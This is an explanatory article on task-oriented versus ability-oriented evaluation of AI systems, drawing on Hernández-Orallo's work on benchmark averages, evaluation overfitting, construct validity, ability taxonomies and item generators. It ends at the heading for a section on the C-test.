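# Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation of AI systems

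## Scoring a fixed set of tasks and inferring an ability

Most evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is task-oriented. An evaluator gives the system a fixed set of problems, scores the answers and reports the result, usually as an average. In ability-oriented evaluation, the evaluator estimates a property of the system, such as its skill at logical reasoning, from the same kind of results, and then uses the estimate to predict how the system will do on problems it has not been tested on.

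José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, drew this distinction in a lecture to a summer school in A Coruña in September 2014, with slides titled *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation* (2014). He wrote the lecture up as a paper, *AI Evaluation* (2016), and also developed the lecture into a journal article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, published in the 2017 volume of *Artificial Intelligence Review*. *AI Evaluation* recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones, although the journal article's subtitle, "from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement", suggests that one approach should replace the other.

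### Two definitions of AI

He starts from an old disagreement over what the field is for. John McCarthy, one of its founders, defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", a wording he repeats in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Marvin Minsky set a lower bar in 1968, defining AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A chess computer that plays well meets Minsky's definition however it works internally, but under McCarthy's definition its play is at most evidence that it is intelligent.

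Hernández-Orallo thinks the field has mostly followed Minsky, so researchers check whether the machine does the task. He thinks this has served them well. A system built for one job often does it more predictably than a person would. But it has also produced what he calls an anomaly: machines keep solving tasks that once seemed to need intelligence, without having any. People then stop counting the task as AI, a habit known as the "AI effect". In his slides, he stamped pictures of driverless vehicles, machine translation and expert systems with the label "Warning! Intelligence NOT included." IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is usually said to have beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, but he would rather say that the research team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

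Hernández-Orallo offers a third definition of AI that avoids the disputed word "intelligence". It defines AI as making machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. This definition creates a problem for evaluation, because a fixed set of problems that developers know in advance does not test for that ability. His examples in 2014 were household robots, assistants and artificial pets, which their owners would adapt to their own purposes. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are now the obvious example. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes how one such model can perform a wide variety of tasks, and how developers can improve it on a specific task at low cost.

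An item is a single question or problem, such as "What is 17 × 24?" (many papers call it an "instance"). A task is the kind of problem the item belongs to, here multiplying two-digit numbers, and one task can yield thousands of items. A benchmark is a published collection of items with a scoring rule, such as five hundred multiplication questions with one point for each exact answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives ImageNet, a collection of labelled images from 2009, as a well-known early example. Performance is how well a system does on a particular set of items, and it changes when the set changes. An ability is a property of the system, inferred from its results, that should hold across different sets of items.

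Nobody observes an ability directly. Hernández-Orallo calls tasks measuring instruments and abilities constructs, properties that have to be conceived and identified before they can be measured. There is still disagreement about what sort of property an ability is.

The distinction between the two approaches is also a matter of degree. A class of tasks may be as narrow as two-digit multiplication or as wide as everything that involves numbers, and the wider the class, the more general the corresponding ability. Hernández-Orallo therefore arranges evaluations on a gradual scale. He places the general game playing competition partway along it. Programs in that competition receive the rules of a game only when the match begins, so they need a more general ability than they would in a chess tournament. But he remarks that many programs that play well there would be helpless at the Atari video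 games used in another well-known benchmark.

He is stricter about the international planning competition, in which programs compete at working out sequences of actions. Although it covers many different problems, he objects to treating it as a measure of the ability to plan, because planning is the entrants' entire goal and they never have to recognize that a problem calls for it. Human engineers do that later, when they decide which of their applications need a planning module.

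### What an average score measures

Most benchmark scores are instances of one formula. Hernández-Orallo writes average performance as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], with the sum running over every item μ in M.

Here Φ is the overall score, π is the system, M is the set of items and μ is one item in it. R(π, μ) is the system's result on that item, which may be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a number of points, or a sum of money. Many systems answer the same question differently on different occasions, and the scoring can be unreliable too, so the formula uses the expected result, E[R(π, μ)], which is the average over many tries. A system that gets an item right seven times in ten has an expected result of 0.7 on it. The weight p(μ) is the probability of the item, and the weights add up to 1. An ordinary percentage score on a benchmark of 500 items gives each item a weight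 of 1/500.

The sum makes sense only if the results on different items are comparable. If one item is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the sum. This is fine if both are amounts in euros, but probably wrong otherwise. Instead of an average, an evaluator can report the worst or the best expected result across the items in M. Reporting the worst gives less credit to systems that collect most of their points on easy items.

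Only one of Φ's three arguments, π, refers to the system, and the other two refer to the test. A benchmark score is therefore a property of the system and a weighted mix of items together, and it can change when either does.

Suppose a system, A, solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. On an even mix of the two, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, or 60%. If four fifths of the items are hard, it scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 42%. The score drops by 18 points even though the system has not changed.

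| System | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Score on an even mix | Score when four fifths are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 50% |

A and B tie on the even mix although they are very different systems, so a buyer who sees only the two scores cannot tell them apart. A beats C on the even mix but loses to it on the harder one, so even the ranking depends on the choice of items. The buyer also cannot recover a system's two success rates from its score, because every pair that adds up to 120% gives 60% on the even mix.

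Real scores have the same weakness. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2025) write that the traditional approach has shown limited power to predict results on individual items, inside or outside the benchmark. They mention an average of 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Someone who knows only that figure can do little better than predict about an 80% chance of success on every new item of the same kind. That estimate will be too low for easy items and too high for hard ones. The figure gives no basis for predicting results on other kinds of items.

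An obvious fix is to report A's success rates separately, as 90% on easy items and 30% on hard ones. Anyone can then calculate A's score for any mix, since each extra percentage point of hard items lowers it by 0.6 of a point. But somebody has to sort the items into easy and hard, and must be able to do so for new items before A has tried them. Items can also be hard for different reasons, such as depending on an obscure fact or taking many steps of reasoning. A system may handle one kind well and the other badly, and the two success rates would not show this.

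Researchers often give little thought to the weights. Hernández-Orallo's example is the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets for comparing machine learning methods. Researchers usually pick 10 or 20 datasets and report how a new method does on them against a few rivals, which they also choose. He points out that an average over items that the method's own inventors picked can be closer to a best-case result. He also criticizes the very common design of running 20 datasets with ten repetitions each, because it provides less information than running 200 datasets once each. He suspects that researchers prefer the smaller set partly because it saves them from preparing 180 more datasets.

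The same problem arises in matches between systems. In chess or poker, the opponents take the place of the items, so a result depends on who else entered. If the opponents change from one year to the next, the results don't directly measure progress. Rating systems such as Elo, which chess players use, help to the extent that some of the same players return.

### Fitting a system to the test

In the example above, the system stayed the same and the items changed. It is at least as common for a benchmark to stay the same for years while developers change their systems to suit it. If the set of items is public and fairly small, they can study it and build in the tricks that work. Hernández-Orallo thinks most systems contain something that their makers learned from the benchmark, and he writes in the slides that such benchmarks "evaluate the researchers, not their systems". This is usually called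 evaluation overfitting, and it need not involve bad faith.

Learning systems can end up with a similar fit without anyone designing one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes language benchmarks for which developers typically trained a model on one part of the data and tested it on another, unseen part with the same distribution. Several of these benchmarks were soon "solved", in the sense that a model reached human-level scores. The results were real, but the test items closely resembled the training data, so the scores did not show how the models would perform on less similar items.

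The extreme form of fitting is the "big switch", a system that recognises which problem it is facing and runs a ready-made solution for it. Hernández-Orallo imagines a robot with a camera that can tell a chess board from a bridge table and starts the matching program. The robot may play both games superbly, but it has no program for a third. Its scores accurately measure its performance at chess and bridge, which is enough for someone who wants only those two games, but they don't show that it is good at games in general.

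In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003), Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, of Monash University in Australia, describe a program of about 960 lines of Perl that answers IQ test questions. The program first searched the question for keywords to identify its type. For example, "what", "which" or "insert", together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", indicated a question about the next number in a series. It then ran the rule for that type of question. For a series, it checked patterns common in IQ tests, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, or the Fibonacci rule, by which each number is the sum of the two before it. For questions that ask for letters that finish one word and begin the next, such as "wi..nt", where "re" gives "wire" and "rent", it searched a list of words until something fitted.

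The program could do very little else. Sanghi and Dowe had ideas for handling number matrices, directions, comparisons and odd-one-out questions but had not implemented them, and the program could not handle pictures. For each question it could not attempt, they gave it the expected score of a random guess, so a picture question with four options earned a quarter of a point. They also retyped most of the questions into a form that the program could process.

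The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, on which the average person scores about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding and badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge. Its average also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Eight of the twelve came from one author, H. J. Eysenck, and the program averaged about 105.5 on those. Weighting the five sources of tests equally, instead of the twelve tests, is also a correct use of the formula, and it lowers the overall average to about 83.

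Sanghi and Dowe (2003) allow that some readers might call the program intelligent, and offer as another conclusion that success at IQ tests is easy to automate because giving such a test takes so little intelligence. Dowe was more direct later. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain that the purpose was to show that conventional IQ tests are not for machines, and never to show that the program was intelligent. They add that the program was an undergraduate's project and took a quarter of a semester's work. Hernández-Orallo sums up the position as unequivocal: the program is not intelligent, and it can pass IQ tests.

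The inference from score to ability fails here because IQ tests, which psychologists have refined on people for over a century, rely on traits that almost all people share. The same score can therefore be good evidence about a person and very poor evidence about a machine. Someone who continues number series well can usually also follow a conversation and notice when a question has changed its form, whereas a small change of wording could defeat the Perl program. This problem matters well beyond IQ tests.

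New items would expose a system that had merely stored the answers, but they can fail to expose a big switch. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the Perl program passed tests it had not seen beforehand, because the new items were of types it already handled. The psychologist Douglas Detterman made this distinction in 2011, when he challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests, beginning with Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Programmers could know the types of test in advance at the first level of his challenge, but not at the second. He would consider a computer truly intelligent only if it passed the second level.

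Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also object, with good reason, that the testers could keep choosing whatever types of question current machines fail, and replace them as soon as machines caught up. Website operators do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that keep automated programs out. Such a test separates people from the machines of a given year, but it has no particular connection with intelligence or any other ability the testers could name.

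### Where task-oriented evaluation is the right choice

Hernández-Orallo still calls task-oriented evaluation the right kind for applications such as engineering, medicine and military devices. For example, a postal service that wants to buy a machine for reading handwritten postcodes can take a random sample of last month's letters, let the machine read them and count the errors. It also knows roughly what a misdirected letter costs. M is then the sample, p follows the real mix of mail, and R is an amount of money. The formula gives the average cost of errors per letter, which is the number the postal service needs.

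The postal service does not need to know whether the machine can read handwriting in general. Even a big switch would do, provided it covered the mail that actually arrives. A simple count of correct readings also requires no theory of what reading ability is or how to estimate it. Evaluators could make mistakes in either, so for a purpose like this an ability estimate would be more expensive and less reliable than the count.

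Supporters of the ability-oriented approach accept much of this. The ADeLe Team, whose method rates each test item by how much it requires of each of 18 capabilities, write that average scores are useful for assessing performance on a specific task, and that they became the standard when specialised models were widespread. The problem, they write, is that an average score assumes the test conditions match the conditions of use.

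That assumption is about how a system is used more than how it is designed. A hospital that uses a general-purpose language model only to assign billing codes to discharge letters can test it on a sample of those letters, much as the postal service did. Once the same model is open to the public, it gets requests of every kind. The mix differs from one user to the next and shifts as people discover new things to ask for, so there is no single p to put into the formula. A fixed set of tasks then gives an exact score for a mix of requests that few users have, and many of the items that will matter do not exist yet.

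A score for a fixed use can also become outdated. If the postal service begins to handle mail from a country where people write differently, its old score no longer applies, and it must draw a new sample and count again. That is a manageable amount of work for one machine with one job, but not for a system with thousands of uses. The case for inferring abilities rests largely on this difference.

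### What an ability-oriented design has to supply

In the lecture paper, Hernández-Orallo calls ability-oriented evaluation much less mature than task-oriented evaluation and warns that some proposals for it may go in the wrong direction. In a short congress paper, he says it is also much more difficult, and the first difficulty he names is defining what an ability is.

Suppose an evaluator has system A's results on the even mix and wants to predict how it will do on a new set in which most items are hard. The evaluator first needs a defensible definition of the ability. "Being good at this benchmark" is inadequate because it has no clear meaning without the benchmark. The definition must determine which items require the ability, and it must fit the systems being tested. Hernández-Orallo advises evaluators to decide at the outset which systems a test is for, because a test for more varied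 systems can assume less about them.

The evaluator also needs enough new items that developers cannot fit their systems to the set. The items should represent the whole ability, not just the part that is easy to write questions about. Hernández-Orallo recommends keeping the items and their weights secret before the test, and if possible afterwards, so that later systems can face the same items. The alternative is a generator, a procedure that produces new items on demand. But the Perl program showed that a generator of familiar item types solves only part of the problem.

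A's 42% followed from its 60% only because the example stipulated which items were hard. In practice, an evaluator also needs a rule that assigns a difficulty to each item before A attempts it. The rule can use other systems' or people's results on the item, as in item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing. It can also use features of the item itself, such as the number of steps in its solution. Hernández-Orallo considers even an approximate measure based on such features very useful, since it does not depend on who took the test.

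Once each item has a difficulty, the evaluator can try to estimate A's level from its right and wrong answers. The estimate needs a margin of error, because nine right answers out of ten are much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000. The evaluator may also have to separate several abilities that the same items require. Some methods use only A's results. Others need results from many systems, so their estimate for A can change when someone adds a new system to the data, even though A has not changed.

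Finally, the design must include a test of the estimate, because someone can calculate a number from any set of results and label it "reasoning" without showing that it measures reasoning. The evaluator has to forecast A's results on items, and preferably on whole tasks, that were not used to make the estimate. The forecast has to be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that A will score 60% again. In this example, the evaluator would announce a forecast close to 42% before anyone runs the harder test, then compare it with the result.

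## What it means to say that an AI system has an ability

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that makes it perform well at many different information-processing tasks. This definition excludes physical strength but includes a robot's control of its limbs. The ability must be necessary for the tasks, meaning that an individual without it does worse at them, but it need not be sufficient. For example, driving a car requires spatial abilities, but many people with good spatial abilities cannot drive. General intelligence is the ability that covers all cognitive tasks.

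Abilities also differ from skills. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo describes skills as things people learn, improve and sometimes forget, such as playing the guitar or programming in Python. Abilities are the capacities that let people acquire skills, and they stay stable for much of adult life. A machine can have a skill without the ability to acquire it, because a developer can program the skill directly.

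This makes the necessity condition hard to apply, since a task that requires an ability in people may not require it in machines. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a running example. Researchers have shown dolphins, sea lions, bears, pigeons, salamanders and people two panels with different numbers of dots, or something similar, and had them pick one. Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in the Florida Keys, got a reward for picking the smaller number. An adult who is allowed to count finds this easy, and a programmer can fairly easily write a program that does it perfectly, using image recognition and simple counting. Whether Talon, the adult and the program share an ability depends on what an ability is.

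### Abilities as classes of tasks

One answer comes from universal psychometrics, a proposal to measure people, other animals, computers, and hybrids and groups of these within a single framework. *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) calls this collection the "machine kingdom" and defines a task as any computable process that a subject can interact with and that ends in a score. The evaluator may give a dolphin and a program different interfaces, provided that the features and difficulty of the items stay the same.

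An ability then corresponds to a class of tasks, and Talon's task belongs to the class of tasks that involve comparing quantities. A wider class corresponds to a more general ability. The widest class contains every possible interactive task that has a score, and it corresponds to general intelligence.

The psychologist E. G. Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. By that definition, no one can say that a test measures intelligence badly. Universal psychometrics first defines an ability by a class of tasks and then treats a test as a sample from that class, so critics can object that the sample is poor. Hernández-Orallo adds that the results are absolute, meaning that, except for social abilities, a subject's level does not depend on who else took the test.

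Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried the idea on people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. They drew the test items for both from one class of environments and built a separate interface for each. The results made sense within each group but less sense when compared, because they did not show how different people and Q-learning really are. Hernández-Orallo thinks the experiment's simplicity was probably to blame, since the environments had no noise, no social behaviour and only simple patterns. But those are also faults in the class of environments, so the test may have measured the ability that corresponds to that class quite well, but that ability may not have been intelligence.

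### Who chooses the class

Even if an evaluation includes every possible task, someone still has to choose how to weight them. Equal weights don't work, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no method does better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. A chess champion and a random number generator would then have the same general intelligence.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed giving each environment μ the weight p(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. A 10-bit description gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit description about one in a million. With these weights, systems can differ in their averages, but the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Hernández-Orallo objects that the definition depends heavily on the choice of machine because the environments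 with the shortest descriptions get so much of the weight. The evaluator no longer picks tasks, but still affects the result by choosing the machine.

The choice of which tasks belong in a class is easier to see with narrower abilities. For example, an evaluator of comparison skills must decide whether comparing dots on a panel belongs in the same class as comparing two piles of fish, or two prices in different currencies. The mathematics does not settle this, but the class-based definition requires the evaluator to state the choice so that others can dispute it.

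Defining an ability as success on a class of tasks also raises a doubt about whether abilities can explain performance. Suppose a program picks the right panel in 98 of 100 trials, and someone says that it did so because it can compare numbers. Under this definition, that statement only restates the program's success without explaining it. There are three main views of what else an ability might be.

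### Causes, summaries and conditionals

On the most demanding view, an ability is something inside the system that produces its results. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. An ability in this sense would explain why a system succeeds, and would give a reason to expect it to succeed on new items that depend on the same ability.

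In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) finds this hard to defend for large language models. Researchers who study the internals of these models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition and the Golden Gate Bridge, but he considers the evidence fragmentary for abilities as broad as reasoning. A defender of Borsboom could accept this and conclude that nobody can yet measure reasoning in these models. Freiesleben thinks that conclusion is too restrictive, because people find the idea of capabilities useful for describing and predicting what models do.

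Evaluators can also use causal methods without finding a cause inside the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, defines "causal capability" as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)).

One measure of a model's ability at a task is its chance of success given what the evaluator does about the other tasks it depends on. The evaluator can supply the correct answers to those tasks, supply wrong ones, or leave the model to work them out. Suppose a question asks how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, and a model gets half of such questions right unaided but 90% right when given the correct heights. Its errors then come mostly from reading the chart, not from subtracting. Unlike an average score, this method can locate a failure in a chain of tasks. But it works by changing the information the model receives, so it does not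 show that the model contains anything we could call an ability to subtract.

A more modest view treats an ability as a useful summary of behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of test samples with similar conditions. Under this definition, a single wrong answer is no evidence of a missing capability, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers. The definition requires no claims about the model's internals, and any evaluator with enough data can apply it. But it gives little reason to expect the pattern to continue under unsampled conditions, which are the ones for which an evaluator most wants an ability estimate.

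On the third view, an ability is a fact about what the system would do if it tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a simpler idea that they think most practitioners hold, namely that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some conditions, such as a suitable prompt. This idea rightly allows a system to have an ability without displaying it. A person who can spot forged Ming vases keeps that ability when the light is too poor to use it, and a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when a user words it differently.

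But the simple idea also counts coincidences as ability. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without adding anything. So Harding and Sharadin count only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying", but don't mean that the model has intentions. An evaluator can check for trying by changing something that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, to see whether the answer changes, and by replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" to see whether the answer stays the same. The model has the ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the items where it passes these checks. If it passes on only a narrow range of items, Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any claim of ability.

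An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds. Showing that the model lacks the ability is harder, because the evaluator would have to rule out success under every untried prompt and setting. In practice, a finding of inability is therefore provisional.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) take a related view of abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed". Fragility is a disposition, since a fragile glass would break if someone dropped it. A disposition is multi-track if it can show itself in several ways. This view restores the generality in Hernández-Orallo's definition that a conditional about a single task lacks.

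Each of these views also requires a definition of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which turns a sequence of text fragments into a score for each possible next fragment. They treat the prompt, the rule for choosing the next fragment and any attached tools as conditions of the test, but allow that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. The system may also be a group. Meertens and colleagues point out that tests of individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do. A buyer who can only get a chatbot together with its filters and instructions should therefore test all three together, while a developer who wants to know what the underlying model might do in another product should vary the filters and instructions.

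### Defining an ability by results or by method

A program could do Talon's task by picking the panel with less ink on it. If all the dots in the test are the same size, fewer dots always means less ink, and the program gets 100 items out of 100 right. But suppose one panel has five dots of one square centimetre each and the other has three dots of four square centimetres each. The panels have 5 and 12 square centimetres of ink, so the program wrongly picks the one with five dots.

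Those who think an ability depends on how the system solves the items can say that this program never compared numbers, even when it scored 100%. An evaluator could have predicted the failure without new items by reading the program's code, but not from the results alone, because any finite set of results fits many different procedures. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores the items with their answers. Hernández-Orallo warns that a task with few items encourages this approach.

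BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. According to Harding and Sharadin, three simple rules could largely explain its success, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote test items on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

The other side can reply that the test was at fault here, not the definition. The ability to compare numbers covers dots of every size, and the ink program fails on many of those items, so its results alone show that it lacks the ability. A definition that prescribed a method would probably prescribe the human one. A dolphin may estimate where an adult counts, but if it is right every time, whatever the dots look like, it would be odd to deny that it can tell which panel has fewer dots. Harding and Sharadin similarly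 grant that a person with a rule of thumb that gives the right answer for every vase can fairly count as able to detect forgeries.

The second position is the better definition for an evaluator who wants to predict results. Two systems that would give the same results on every item in the class, under all conditions, should get the same forecast, however differently they work. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test could not tell such systems apart, so it cannot settle whether a model has "genuine" understanding or is only sensitive to which words occur together. The answer matters to philosophers but would not change the forecast.

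Evaluators see results on only a sample of the items in the class, so knowing the method is useful evidence, even if it isn't part of the definition. The checks that Harding and Sharadin propose would expose the ink program, because its choice changes when the dots get bigger but their number stays the same. However, an evaluator would think of making that change only if they suspected that size might matter, which someone who had seen the code would suspect at once.

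### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about a closely related problem called construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Freiesleben compares three influential accounts, including Borsboom's causal view.

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane developed the inferential account. They ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, and leave aside whether the construct exists. A firm that picks a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score would have to defend each step from the score to that decision. Freiesleben agrees that this avoids Borsboom's difficulties, but he finds it too broad because it makes ethical and practical consequences part of validity. He also thinks it gives evaluators little help deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted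 that theoretical constructs typically need something more.

Freiesleben draws on Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe. For reasoning, the network might include links to tasks such as continuing number series and judging syllogisms. It might also include the expectations that good reasoners tend to have good working memory and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence.

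In his proposal, researchers draw the network before they write any benchmarks. They then build a benchmark for each task and check that its items represent the task, that it largely agrees with an independent benchmark for the same task, and that, where its score stands in for a practical skill, the score correlates strongly with that skill. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, the researchers score all the models on a leaderboard and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts.

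If they do not, either the benchmarks or the network may be wrong, and there is no general rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. He mentions studies in which language models did very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. The tests could be at fault, or reasoning could relate to memory differently in these models than in people. Changing the network to fit these results would change what "reasoning" means.

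Borsboom objects that hardly any psychological term can be defined by its relations alone. Freiesleben answers that psychologists have had to work with networks of few relations because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas it is easy to run one more benchmark on a language model. This addresses the shortage of data well, but it is a weaker answer to Borsboom's other objection, that no correlation, however large, can establish what a test measures. Freiesleben concedes that coherent correlations fall short of Borsboom's standard, but argues that if there are causes, they will produce correlations, so a network that doesn't match the data is suspect on both his account and Borsboom's.

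His account is therefore useful for rejecting bad reasoning benchmarks, but benchmarks that meet its standard may still all allow the same shortcut. If every benchmark for comparing quantities used dots of equal size, the ink program would do well on all of them and their scores would agree.

### Where lists of abilities come from

For a first network, Freiesleben recommends the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities. Psychologists built it up over decades with factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three levels. At the top is *g*, a general factor that many psychologists interpret as general intelligence. Below it are ten broad factors:

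- fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which are roughly reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge
- quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing
- short-term memory, and long-term storage and retrieval
- visual processing and auditory processing
- processing speed, and reaction or decision speed

The bottom level contains many narrow abilities. Hernández-Orallo notes that the broad factors roughly match the chapters of an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning, perception and language, but he doubts that the list suits machines. In the OECD chapter, he argues that a list drawn from human populations may group two quite different things only because they go together in humans, or separate similar things because they depend on different parts of the human brain or different genes. He also does not regard processing speed as an ability.

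In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold listed 14 abilities meant to apply to both people and machines. They combined the broad factors of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence with research areas from animal cognition and AI, and with two lists that other researchers had proposed for testing general AI systems. They listed two abilities separately if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

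| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Memory processes | Storing information and recovering it when needed |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving and manipulating things, in physical or virtual surroundings |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, symbols and movement in images |
| Auditory processing | Processing speech, music and other sound, including in noise |
| Attention and search | Finding the relevant parts of incoming information |
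| Planning, sequential decision-making and acting | Anticipating the consequences of actions and choosing among them |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | Understanding language and other representations, and expressing ideas |
| Communication | Exchanging information so that a message has the intended effect |
| Emotion and self-control | Understanding others' emotions and controlling one's own |
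| Navigation | Moving oneself or objects safely from place to place |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples, instructions and demonstrations |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Inferring new information from quantities, probabilities or logic |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend |
| Metacognition and confidence assessment | Judging one's own limits and chances of success |

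Hernández-Orallo says that two abilities should count as different when they could conceivably rely on different mechanisms, as with deductive and inductive inference, even though his rule for separating abilities seems to concern only results. Deciding how many abilities there are therefore raises the question of method, which defining abilities by results was supposed to avoid.

The word "conceivably" also permits far more than 14 abilities. For example, the list combines quantitative and logical reasoning, even though a pocket calculator can do arithmetic but not logic puzzles. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that he and Vold had to compromise to keep the number manageable. The ADeLe Team, which had other purposes, ended up with 18 scales. The list is usable because it can be paired with a rubric, a set of written criteria for deciding whether a given task requires each ability. Readers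 can then check the decision, which is harder with a statistical factor.

### IQ tests for machines

If the structure of abilities may differ between people and machines, so may the meaning of individual test items. This was the main issue in the exchange that followed Detterman's 2011 proposal to give Watson an IQ test. Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, offered to write a special battery of tests with his editorial board and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research. Watson would receive an actual IQ score, though Detterman doubted that anyone would accept the offer soon.

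Dowe and Hernández-Orallo sympathised with part of this. They thought IQ tests a much better guide to machine intelligence than chess, *Jeopardy!* or Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. But they objected that everything psychologists know about IQ items comes from giving them to people. Tests for small children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals do cover some of what IQ tests take for granted, but they also assume a good deal about the subject.

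They also argued that the statistics behind the tests do not carry over to machines. Psychologists call an item hard when few people solve it, but there is no average machine to measure difficulty against, and a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. A test's correlation with *g* in people also does not show whether an unintelligent machine can pass it. Machines can do arithmetic, which correlates weakly with *g*, but Sanghi and Dowe's short program could also complete series, which correlates strongly. Reading distorted letters probably correlates weakly, yet the machines of the time struggled with it. Hernández-Orallo adds that reaction time correlates with intelligence in people, but nobody would expect the same of computers, where a faster chip is enough to shorten it.

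Other researchers have disagreed sharply about whether human tests are valid for machines, and Besold and Hernández-Orallo note that some have ignored the question. The argument from populations has perhaps weakened since 2012. Today's large language models resemble one another in design and training text far more than "machines" in general do, so it makes more sense to calculate correlations across them. But a leaderboard is an odd population, since a company can shift the correlations by adding ten slightly different versions of one model. Freiesleben also points out that the training text may well include items from published psychological tests, so an item that requires reasoning from a person may require only recall from the model.

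Freiesleben would start from the CHC model, though he recognizes that it describes human minds and may need revision for language models. He would do so partly because people who hear that a language model is good at reasoning will understand "reasoning" in its ordinary human sense. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would instead start from computation, defining the ability mathematically and deriving each item's difficulty from the item itself. They accept that such universal tests would be less efficient than tests made for a known kind of subject. Evaluators who know what sort of machine they are testing can use a tailored test, as psychologists do with people, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo see no alternative to a universal test for a machine about which nothing is known.

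## How item generators make new test items on demand

An ability is supposed to hold across different sets of items, so it should be tested on items that nobody could prepare the system for one at a time. A system can pass a short public list with just a lookup table. A long public list is not much better for testing language models, because developers train them on a large share of the public web. An item generator replaces the list with a procedure that the evaluator can run on the day of the test to produce new items.

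Some generators are very simple. To make an addition item, a program picks two numbers at random from a range. Hernández-Orallo also gives sudoku puzzles and mazes as examples. A program can draw a maze with more or fewer walls, as long as there is a way out.

Random choice does not guarantee good items, because the generator also has to cover the class of tasks that defines the ability and vary the features that matter within that class. A generator that only adds two numbers from 1 to 9 has 81 possible items and never tests whether a system can carry digits across several columns. The answers must also be checkable. A program can calculate a sum or check every row, column and box of a sudoku, but a sentence has many acceptable translations. Hernández-Orallo's version of a translation task draws its texts from a large, finite collection instead of generating them.

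Evaluators most easily overlook the need to keep irrelevant features from giving the answer away. In the dot-comparison task given to Talon the dolphin, a program could find the panel with fewer dots by picking the one with less ink. Hernández-Orallo's generator varies the size of the dots as well as their number, but this only partly removes the clue. Suppose one panel has three dots and the other has five, and all the dots on a panel have the same area, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 square centimetres. The three-dot panel has less ink in 12 of the 16 possible combinations of sizes, so the program would score 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. To make ink useless as a clue, the evaluator has to balance the items so that the panel with fewer dots has more ink half the time.

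### The C-test

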